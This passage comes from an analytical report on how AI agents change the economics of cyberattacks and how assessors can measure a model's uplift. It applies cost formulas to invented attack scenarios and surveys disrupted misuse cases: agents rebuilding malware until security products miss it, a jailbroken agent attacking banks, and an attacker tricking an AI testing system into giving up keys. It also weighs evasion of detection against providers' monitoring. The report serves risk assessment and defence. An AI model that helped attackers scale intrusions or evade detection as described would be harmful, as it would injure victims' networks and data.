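| Gain, at $10,000 per success | $10,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| Result before fixed costs | $10,000 loss | $160,000 profit | $20,000 profit |

Although the agents succeed only a quarter as often as the human operators, they turn a loss into a large profit. They also make smaller targets worth attacking. An attack breaks even when *g* equals *c/p*, which is $20,000 by hand and $2,000 with agents. These operators previously had no financial reason to attack an organisation from which they could extract $5,000, however weak its defences, but with agents they would profit. The many badly defended organisations that Murphy and Stone describe, which escaped because nobody had time to attack them, are in this position.

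These attacks are still not scalable by Herley's definition, because 800 targets would cost twice as much as 400. The agents have only lowered the cost per target, so the operators would lose money again if the chance of success fell below 1%.

The formula doesn't suit every attacker. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers with a motive other than money, as well as the patient, well-funded groups that usually work for states. A spy agency can accept a loss on every target. For such a group, the useful part of the example is the number of targets its staff can handle, which rises from 5 to 400 regardless of profit.

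### Supervision

Half an hour of human time per target is optimistic but not absurd. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the human approvals that Anthropic timed for entry and data theft took between 7 and 30 minutes in total. That total may not include the time spent checking the AI's false claims.

An average can also hide where the time goes. Suppose each attempt needs six minutes of attention, and each success needs another eight hours because someone has to examine the data and negotiate with the victim. With *H* hours available, *a* hours per attempt and *b* extra hours per success, the number of targets is:

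N = H / (a + pb) = 200 / (0.1 + 0.05 × 8) = 400

The total is the same as before, but four-fifths of the time now goes on the 20 successes. If a better agent halved the attention per attempt, the operators could reach only 444 targets. If it halved the work after a success, they could reach 667. An assessor who times only the break-in would miss this difference, so failed and successful runs are worth timing separately.

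More recent cases suggest that some human work no longer grows with the number of targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it stole. One group, GTG-20006, ran an espionage operation that Anthropic considers consistent with the work of a known Russian state group. Its operator stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind its automated workflows. That effort belongs in *F* because the improved instructions can be used against every later target.

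### Computing

The example's $50 for computing is low compared with the cost of the hardest recent tests. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the median cost was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The operators would still make about $113,000 in the week at $168, but only $8,400 at $429, and a modest fixed cost would exceed that. Those runs were against a better defended network than most, so attacks on weak targets may cost less.

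Run times from the same tests can be used to convert a weekly total of intrusions into the number running at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If 400 such runs start evenly over the 168 hours of a week, about 37 are in progress at any moment (400 × 15.4 / 168). With the slower model, at 42.6 hours, the figure is about 101, and neither number would require a large organisation.

Some attackers also avoid paying for computing. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminal groups it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. For about three weeks, one of them used an AI access key stolen from a victim. With a stolen key, the attacker's activity appears to be the victim's, and the victim pays for the computing. In the example, this would raise the weekly profit only from $160,000 to $180,000, so free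 computing matters much less than the drop in human labour. Stolen keys also run out, or their owners cancel them. An operator with an open-weight model and suitable hardware faces neither problem.

### Passwords and other ways in

Most of the GTG-50014 intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys, so the supply of these limited how many networks the agents could enter. Adding more agents alone wouldn't raise that limit.

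One French-speaking operator in that group greatly increased the supply. Ten rented servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside. A second system collected keys from GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The two systems together provided the initial access for most of the operator's breaches that Anthropic confirmed.

Searches of this kind weaken Florêncio and Herley's explanation for why careless people escape harm. They also help attackers identify worthwhile targets. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest, such as a working key. Much of the search was ordinary automation that needs no AI, so an assessor should not attribute all of the increase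 to the model.

Easy targets also attract competitors. Florêncio and Herley point out that when several attackers find the same victims, each can expect only a share of the gain. In the invented example, if five groups with similar agents reached the same victims and split the proceeds, *g* would fall from $10,000 to $2,000 and the profit would disappear. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a real case of crowding, which followed the disclosure of a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's software. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days and five more within seven. Crowding limits the attackers' profits, but it does little to help the victims, since several groups may break in instead of one.

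### Turning data into money

Criminals often find breaking in easier than profiting from it. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of mules limits the number of thefts, however many passwords the thieves hold. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

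If banks or other services block a share *s* of the attempts to collect, the formula becomes:

profit = N((1 − s)pg − c) − F

With the agents' figures, the operators stop making money once *s* reaches 80%. This kind of safeguard works even if no one detects the intrusion itself.

Herley wrote mainly about thefts from individuals, but extorting companies avoids part of the obstacle. GTG-50014's members threatened to release suppliers' data together with data from the suppliers' customers, so a single negotiation could cover many victims. One member ran an automated shop for stolen card details. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that member had broken into and extorted.

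These cases don't show a typical gain. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. Anthropic reports the demand but no payment. Using the demand as *g* in the formula would make almost any attack look profitable, because at $1.5 million a success rate of one in 10,000 would cover the $100 cost of an attempt.

### Detection that stops all copies together

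Defenders have an advantage against many copies of one agent that they lack against many separate human attackers. Copies with the same model and scaffolding tend to use similar tools in a similar order and make similar mistakes. A defender who learns to recognise this behaviour in one network can look for it in others. Herley makes the same point about mass attacks in general, which reach so many people that somebody notices and raises an alarm that helps everyone else.

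In the last column of the table, defenders recognise the method after 50 attempts, which cuts the expected successes from 20 to 2.5. The operators still make $20,000 before fixed costs if they stop at once, but they lose $15,000 if they don't notice and pay for all 400 attempts.

Whether the warning comes in time depends on how the operators schedule the attempts. If they spread 400 attempts evenly over a week, the fiftieth starts after about 21 hours. A defender who needed 21 hours to notice the first attempt and alert the other defenders would protect the remaining 350 targets. But if the operators launched all 400 within an hour, and each took about 15 hours, the same warning would arrive after most of them had finished. Running intrusions at the same time is more dangerous than spreading the same number out, unless defenders share warnings faster than the agents work. However, a sudden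 burst is easier to notice.

The provider of a hosted model is in a good position to warn others about simultaneous intrusions, because its logs may show every attempt, while each victim sees only one. An operator can make the pattern harder to detect by spreading the work over several accounts or stolen keys. With an open-weight model, no provider is monitoring use, so the victims have to find the pattern by sharing information with each other.

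Attackers can also try to make the copies look different. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious programs, then alter and rebuild any that were recognised until they passed. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get past conventional detection faster than defenders can update it. The case is strong evidence against relying on fingerprints of known malicious files, but weaker evidence against detection by behaviour, because Anthropic describes agents rebuilding the tools, not changing how the group behaved inside a network.

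Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, expect attacks by agents to be far harder to detect than traditional ones. They propose decoy systems that attract agents and record how they work. They also propose a standard format for model providers to report attacks, and an exchange through which model and cloud providers would share warnings and act together. In the example, these measures would bring the number of attempts before recognition below 50.

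Shared behaviour also makes the results less predictable. Suppose each of 400 attempts has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the attackers can count on roughly 20 successes. But if every attempt relies on the same trick, and it works either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 5% chance of 400 successes and a 95% chance of none. The average is 20 in both cases. Real campaigns fall between the two, so an assessor who reports only an average may overlook a small chance of a very large attack.

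### What counts as one intrusion

Anthropic's cases are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Case | Organisations attacked directly | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020, campaign against the AI industry | About 30 in about four days | Every route to the intended prize failed |
| GTG-50014, breach of one software supplier | 1 | Data from about 200 of the supplier's customers |
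| GTG-50014, breach of another supplier | 1 | Data from thousands of customers |
| GTG-10007, espionage by Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 | Three successes described |
| GTG-20006, espionage linked to Russia | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations |

The GTG-50020 campaign is the closest of these to the invented example. The attacker had tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its access keys. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies, adapting one successful method slightly for each. The attacker was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen approaches all failed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the roughly 30 companies the attacker broke into.

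At 40 hours each, 30 intrusions by hand would take 1,200 hours, or 30 people working ten hours a day for four days. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because human experts who repeated one method would also get faster. The campaign also doesn't prove that 30 intrusions ran at once, since Anthropic describes several agents working in parallel on one target, under human direction, before moving on to the next. The campaign shows that an attacker with agents can make many attempts quickly, but it provides no success rate for the formula.

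The GTG-10007 case provides slightly more information. Three successes among about 50 targets would be a 6% success rate, close to the 5% in the example. But Anthropic does not present the three as a complete list, and some of the 50 may be organisations that the group only studied from outside.

The supplier breaches reached far more victims, but the one that exposed about 200 customers counts as a single intrusion because the attacker entered one supplier's network. It increased the gain and the harm per success without increasing the number of attempts, so criminals could cause damage on this scale without running intrusions in parallel. Copying 200 customers' data from one supplier's system may also need little more than one well-written program, so the figure of 200 is weak evidence of how many separate networks agents can handle.

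The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. These tokens let software enter an account without a password. The whole operation took about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. Each company that the attacker entered with a token would count as a further intrusion. Anthropic reports the theft but doesn't say how many tokens the attacker used.

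Counting agents would be misleading too. In GTG-10007, a lead agent split up the work and passed it to many others, which could all be working inside one network. The group also used 13 agents to collect publicly available documents, which involved no intrusion. It is clearer to count attempts, networks entered and organisations harmed separately.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical misuser achieves. None of the hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The cases are better evidence of what operators had managed by August 2026 than of what operators could do with the newest models.

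### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

If agents were making attacks much cheaper, one might expect attackers to use more of the known flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 recorded flaws in 2026 up to 13 November, about twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that searches with AI account for most of the increase. Its catalogue of flaws exploited in real attacks lists 1,363 of the 100,222, about 1.4%.

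The number of exploited flaws has risen even though the percentage is steady, because the total is much larger. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025, and the 2026 figure was already about 54% higher with nearly seven weeks of the year left. The percentage has been steady only within 2026, as *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025.

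The rise seems to have come mostly after June. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. Garrity judged the effect of AI "real but modest". If VulnCheck kept counting the same way, it added another 868 exploited flaws in the next four and a half months. That would be a sharp acceleration, though differences in counting may explain part of it. Zero Day Clock, a public website that combines VulnCheck's catalogue with several others, lists only 674 for the first eight months.

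The site also deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now register flaws, so the number of records grows even when attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public, so the newest flaws look safer than they are. The 1.4% is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the number of exploited flaws is more informative.

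Even that number doesn't measure how many intrusions take place, because the catalogue gains one entry whether attackers use a flaw once or against thousands of organisations. A large increase in parallel attacks could leave it almost unchanged if the agents kept using the same few flaws. Google's separate and much narrower count, which Greig reports, rose from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly turning published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a large number of zero-days.

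## Testing whether public hacking tools still make a model's help unimportant

Counts of exploited flaws don't show how much AI contributed, because attackers could have exploited many of the same flaws with public scanners and published attack code. To measure what a particular model adds, an assessor has to run the same attack with and without it.

### Running the comparison

The assessor keeps the attackers' skill, the targets and the time allowed the same, and changes only the help. Suppose three groups of equally skilled people each have a week to break into 20 similar, weakly defended test networks. The first group has only public tools, such as scanners, penetration-testing software and published exploits. The second also has the best open-weight model already available, and the third has the public tools and the new model. In this invented example, the groups break into 2, 6 and 14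 networks respectively.

The new model adds 12 successes to what public tools achieve alone, but only 8 to what attackers could already do with a downloaded model. A developer can make the model look more or less dangerous by reporting only one of these numbers.

| Baseline | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools alone | Everything AI adds to the attack | Exaggerates what withholding the new model would prevent, because attackers could use another model |
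| An older hosted model | What the latest upgrade adds | Counts the older model as available even if its provider blocks attackers, and treats any harm it already causes as normal |
| The best open-weight model | What the new model adds to help that nobody can withdraw | Can show a small increase at every release while the total grows large |

Each model also has to get the same computing budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests that measured tasks by how long they take a person to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. A tester who gave a new model the larger budget and an old one the smaller would mistake the effect of the extra tokens for greater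 ability.

Hints can make the older model look too good. AISLE, a start-up with its own system for finding flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models it tested, some of them small and cheap, detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Claude Mythos Preview. But AISLE had given them the relevant piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models therefore knew where to look, and also what kind of flaw to look for. A comment under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* adds that the models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 cases. At that rate, a search of 1,000 pieces of code containing ten flaws would produce about 660 false reports.

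AISLE later had small models scan whole programs. *System Over Model* reports that the models repeatedly found the same flaw, as well as new ones that the software's maintainers confirmed. This largely answers the objection about hints, but an attacker would still have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the total cost, including checking, of reaching a fixed standard of quality.

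### What published comparisons have found

The best public comparisons compare one model with another. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Each model got the same instructions and two hours per flaw, with some of the software's protections switched off. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, built them for 15.

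In July, a comparison using an open-weight model as the baseline gave a similar result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

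None of these tests includes a group with public tools and no model. The nearest substitute is AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. So these tests provide much more evidence about how models differ than about how much AI adds to public tools, the comparison the original case for leniency depended on.

The answer also depends on the skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit-building but was less sure of one in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than in their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had begun giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools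 had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### When public tools make an agent more dangerous

A scanner may list thousands of possible weaknesses, but somebody still has to work out which are real, choose a way in and adapt a published exploit to the network. An AI agent can do much of that work, as GTG-1002's did with mostly ordinary tools. The abundance of public tools therefore no longer makes a model's help unimportant, as it would if models and tools did the same job. Each additional tool extends what an agent can attempt, which makes the agent more dangerous.

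An assessor can test this by adding two groups, one with the new model but no public tools and one with neither. The calculation is:

(both − tools only) − (model only − neither)

Suppose the group with both the model and the tools enters 14 networks, the group with only the tools enters 2, the group with only the model enters 7, and the group with neither enters none. The model then adds 12 networks with the tools and 7 without them, a difference of 5. The argument from autonomy predicts a positive difference like this one. A negative difference would suggest that the tools replace some of the model's help.

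Very easy targets can distort the result. If public tools alone were enough to break into 19 of the 20 networks, the model could add only one more, however capable it was. A model that writes its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, no longer needs the public ones, so the result could also be close to zero even though the model's help would still be important.

A campaign in October 2026 is an example of this combination. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company TrendAI examined servers that attackers had left exposed. One operator was using CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that divides an attack among 44 agents. In a short period, the tool tested weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each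 in the same format.

TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Attackers were looking for the same weaknesses as before, but could now try thousands at once. That supports the argument that agents make public tools more dangerous, although the article doesn't say how many of the 19 organisations the attacker entered. The researchers also don't know which AI model the attacker used, so the case can't show what any particular model added.

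Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects the same change even for expert work. He recommends assuming that a group's capacity to build exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs, though he presents this as a scenario worth preparing for and not as a certainty.

### The reply from public agents and open-weight models

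Public hacking tools now include AI agents. According to Anthropic, public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the GTG-1002 campaign. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, used an open-source platform whose agents tested and exploited a target's web applications without supervision.

These frameworks need a model, and capable models are public too. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help with hacking. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reports that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

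So a defender of leniency can restate the original argument: attackers who can't use one hosted model will combine a public framework with an open-weight model, and the restriction will mostly inconvenience honest users. This is a good reply if open-weight models are nearly as capable as the restricted one, but if they are far behind, the restriction still denies attackers some capability.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that performed about as well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of many hacking tests.

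| Estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | Nearly 7 months |
| The Decoder, open models in general | About 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

In December 2026, AISI judged that the gap between hosted and open-weight models had broadly held. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released its hosted model Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. On AISI's ranges, at least, that happened at the early end of their forecast.

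Even when the lag in months is steady, the difference in ability can be large. Kimi K3 came out only about three months after Mythos Preview but was far worse at building exploits. K3.1 Pro failed to complete AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already solved Zero Energy, which AISI had described a week earlier as its hardest range to date. So in December 2026, restrictions on the strongest hosted models still withheld abilities that attackers couldn't get from a downloadable model.

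Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag, though perhaps not by much. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model. K3.1 Pro might have been stronger without that step, but it still matched Mythos 5. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security companies evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

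### What a delay is worth

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns against treating the gap between release dates as the delay that attackers experience. Some attackers may find a substitute sooner, such as by using a stolen key to a hosted model, while others may need extra weeks to get an open-weight model working. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, although attackers with money can rent it. Price is otherwise a small obstacle. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

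The value of a restriction can be written as:

V = u × d × L + A

*L* is the number of months until attackers have a good substitute, *d* is the extra harm the new model would cause in each of those months, and *u* is the share of that harm the restriction prevents. *A* is the later harm that defenders avoid by using the extra time well. If *L* is five months, *d* is $10 million and *u* is 60%, the delay itself prevents $30 million of harm. If defenders also fix enough flaws to reduce harm by $5 million a month for the following year, *A* is another $60 million.

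In this example, most of the benefit comes from what defenders do with the time. AISI also describes the lag as time to prepare. But the time helps less if repairs are slow. In April 2026, the maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found.

The delay also recurs with each new model. If developers restrict every new model until open-weight ones catch up, attackers who depend on open-weight models stay about five months behind. Defenders outside the vetted programmes fall behind too, which counts against restriction. For a hosted model that is no better than the best open-weight one, *d* is close to zero, and the objection that attackers could use an open-weight model instead largely holds.

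### How the baseline drifts

Measuring each model against its competitors creates a further problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

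Each such decision can look reasonable while the total risk grows. If every developer accepts a model that is 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though no developer has reported an increase of more than 10%. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could also fall suddenly, if one company's weak safeguards lead several others to lower theirs at once.

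The comparison is hard to check as well. A company may overestimate a competitor's model based on its published scores, or underestimate safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Williams and colleagues also point out that attackers can combine models with different strengths, so a second model may add risk even if it is no better overall than the first.

An assessor can limit the drift by reporting results against a fixed baseline, such as public tools alone or the models available in a particular year, as well as the current one. The first comparison shows how far the total help available to attackers has risen, and the second shows how much of it one developer can still prevent.

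### Known flaws and zero-days

Public tools help most with known flaws, because a scanner can check for a weakness that somebody has already described but has no ready-made test for a zero-day. An assessor should therefore score a model's help with known flaws separately from its help with zero-days, since the model could add little to the first kind of attack and a great deal to the second.

Some known flaws have no public exploit yet. When a software company publishes a repair, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong and attack users who haven't updated. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, also turned Firefox repairs into exploits before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000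 each. A test that assumes public tools cover every known flaw would miss much of what the models contribute.

The most detailed account of zero-days is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). It reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest it describes had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a computer remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems.

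Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. This is good evidence that the model was finding real flaws, but weaker evidence for the full count of thousands, because Anthropic sent the most severe-looking reports for review first and the rest may be less reliable.

Anthropic reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, had already found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. But it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Counting only the flaws found would miss most of that difference.

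The group GTG-10007 was already using less capable models to look for zero-days. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, though one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group attacked about 50 organisations and also ran a research programme that kept working while its operators were away. One part of the programme, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

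Anthropic calls these findings "possible", so the number of usable flaws may be smaller, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. It used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos, so a baseline that included older models would have counted this help as already available. Nobody knows what the same people would have found without AI, so this case can't be used to measure uplift. It does show that by 2026 attackers were getting help from hosted models that went well beyond looking up public information.

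### Published research in biology

Scientific papers also make a lot of biological information public, but developers haven't concluded that their models may therefore help anyone apply it. If Anthropic's distinction between easily found facts and repeated, detailed help also holds for hacking, the fact that an exploit is public is a poor reason to let an agent choose it, adapt it and use it on somebody's network.

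The argument that open-weight models make restrictions pointless applies to biology as well as hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Hosted models still have biology safeguards. Someone who thinks that open-weight models make restrictions pointless only for hacking therefore needs to identify another difference between the fields, such as a biological attacker's need for a laboratory.

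### Models H and W

Suppose H, the hosted model, produced the invented results from the start of this section, and W, the open-weight model, does equally well. Each enters 14 of the 20 weakly defended networks, compared with 2 for public tools alone and 6 for the best earlier open-weight model. On these targets, either model's help clearly matters even though public tools are available.

If H is released before W, its provider can withhold an advantage of 8 networks from attackers until W or something similar appears. Once W is public, H gives attackers with the hardware to run W no further advantage on this test, so blocking H mainly stops people who can't or won't run W.

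W's developer can't use H as a baseline in the same way, because H's provider can refuse requests and ban attackers, so attackers may not have its help even though it exists. The right baseline for W is the earlier open-weight model. The increase of 8 over that model is permanent because nobody can recall W's weights. If each developer used the other's model as its baseline, both would report an increase of zero.

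The test so far covers only weakly defended networks, which may contain many known flaws. To learn whether H and W also find zero-days, the assessor would need a second set of targets with every published flaw patched. Public tools should achieve very little against those targets, so even a few successes by H or W would add substantially to what public tools can do.

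## Testing whether attacks still need skilled operators

To find out whether skill still matters, an assessor has to give the same agent to people with different amounts of training and compare how they do. A test of public tools instead keeps the attackers' skill the same and varies the help they get. Breaking skill into parts also helps, because agents have replaced some parts much more than others.

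### The parts of an operator's skill

In the cases Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, people still chose most of the targets, but choosing them often takes little skill. An attacker who will accept any victim can start from a scanner's list, and GTG-10007's agents extended their own list after each search. Expertise matters more to a spy who wants the plans for one drone and must work out which suppliers hold them.

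GTG-1002 built its own scaffolding in 2025, but attackers can now download frameworks such as PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI or Artex, a Chinese tool that carries out simulated break-ins automatically. An ordinary programming agent may also be enough. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who used AI for penetration testing, 54% relied mainly on general programming agents such as Claude Code, and only 16% on customised workflows.

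Agents can partly judge their own results, though they still make false claims. Yu and colleagues also ran a trial in which 40 people spent eight hours attacking a test network, half of them with an AI agent. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by participants with AI, compared with about 19% for those without it. When one participant asked the model to review its own report, it found inconsistencies, reran the test and corrected the details. Attackers can also check many results more easily than a reviewer can, for example by trying to log in with a stolen password.

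Agents have improved fastest at recovering from failure. TechInformed reported that, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, agents lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors without a person. By December, UK AISI had watched GPT-6.2 Astra recover from its own mistakes throughout Zero Energy. Operators can also replace some skill with money by paying for more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and raising that limit requires no technical knowledge from the operator.

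With weaker models, a person's persistence can still decide the outcome. In Yu and colleagues' trial, when one participant's model reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. Anyone can tell a model to try again, but knowing which of several systems to spend the remaining time on probably takes some experience.

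Beginners seem to be worst at hiding their tracks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who breached 14 companies but left obvious holes in his own security. Faisal, in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, reports a similar case that the security company SOCRadar reconstructed in November 2026. A French speaker with almost no technical skill gave an agent 1,801 orders in misspelled everyday language over nine days, and it attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls. The operator left every order and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an unprotected server.

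These cases exaggerate how careless attackers are, because researchers mostly learn about the ones who make mistakes. Experienced attackers can be careless too, as when a member of GTG-50014 exposed a server and several access keys. An agent can help disguise malicious programs, as GTG-20006's did, but it won't necessarily warn an operator that their own server is open to the public.

Making money from an attack also still depends largely on human skill, because an agent can write a threatening email but the attacker has to persuade the victim to pay. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that seven suspects in South Korea allegedly stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. They demanded about $272,000 in total from 38 of them. Parzl (2026), in *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur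 210 Dollar*, a short report on a small German news site, puts the ransom paid at only $210. If that is right, the group collected less than 0.1% of what it demanded.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The largest body of evidence about attackers' skill comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

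They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them, so that a missing part would not reduce the whole score to zero. Someone who used Claude to write working malware could therefore score highly even if Anthropic knew of no victim.

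The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to more people using the model for live operations inside networks, but acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. The percentages alone don't show that the number of dangerous attackers grew. Suppose a provider finds 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones, so the riskier share is 33%. If 60 of the low-risk users then move to other models, that share rises to 56%, even though there are still only 50 riskier accounts.

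To test whether skill mattered, Guru and colleagues separated their rating of each attacker's technical skill from the total score and compared it with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. Removing the skill rating barely changed the overall ranking of accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

This fits the idea that AI lets unskilled people do what experts do, but there are other explanations. Experts may need less from the model, which would lower the part of their score that measures its contribution. They may also be better at avoiding bans, so the most capable attackers may be missing from the sample. People's skill is also hard to judge from their requests when an agent does most of the work. The ranking would also have changed little if the skill rating had only a small weight in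 the total.

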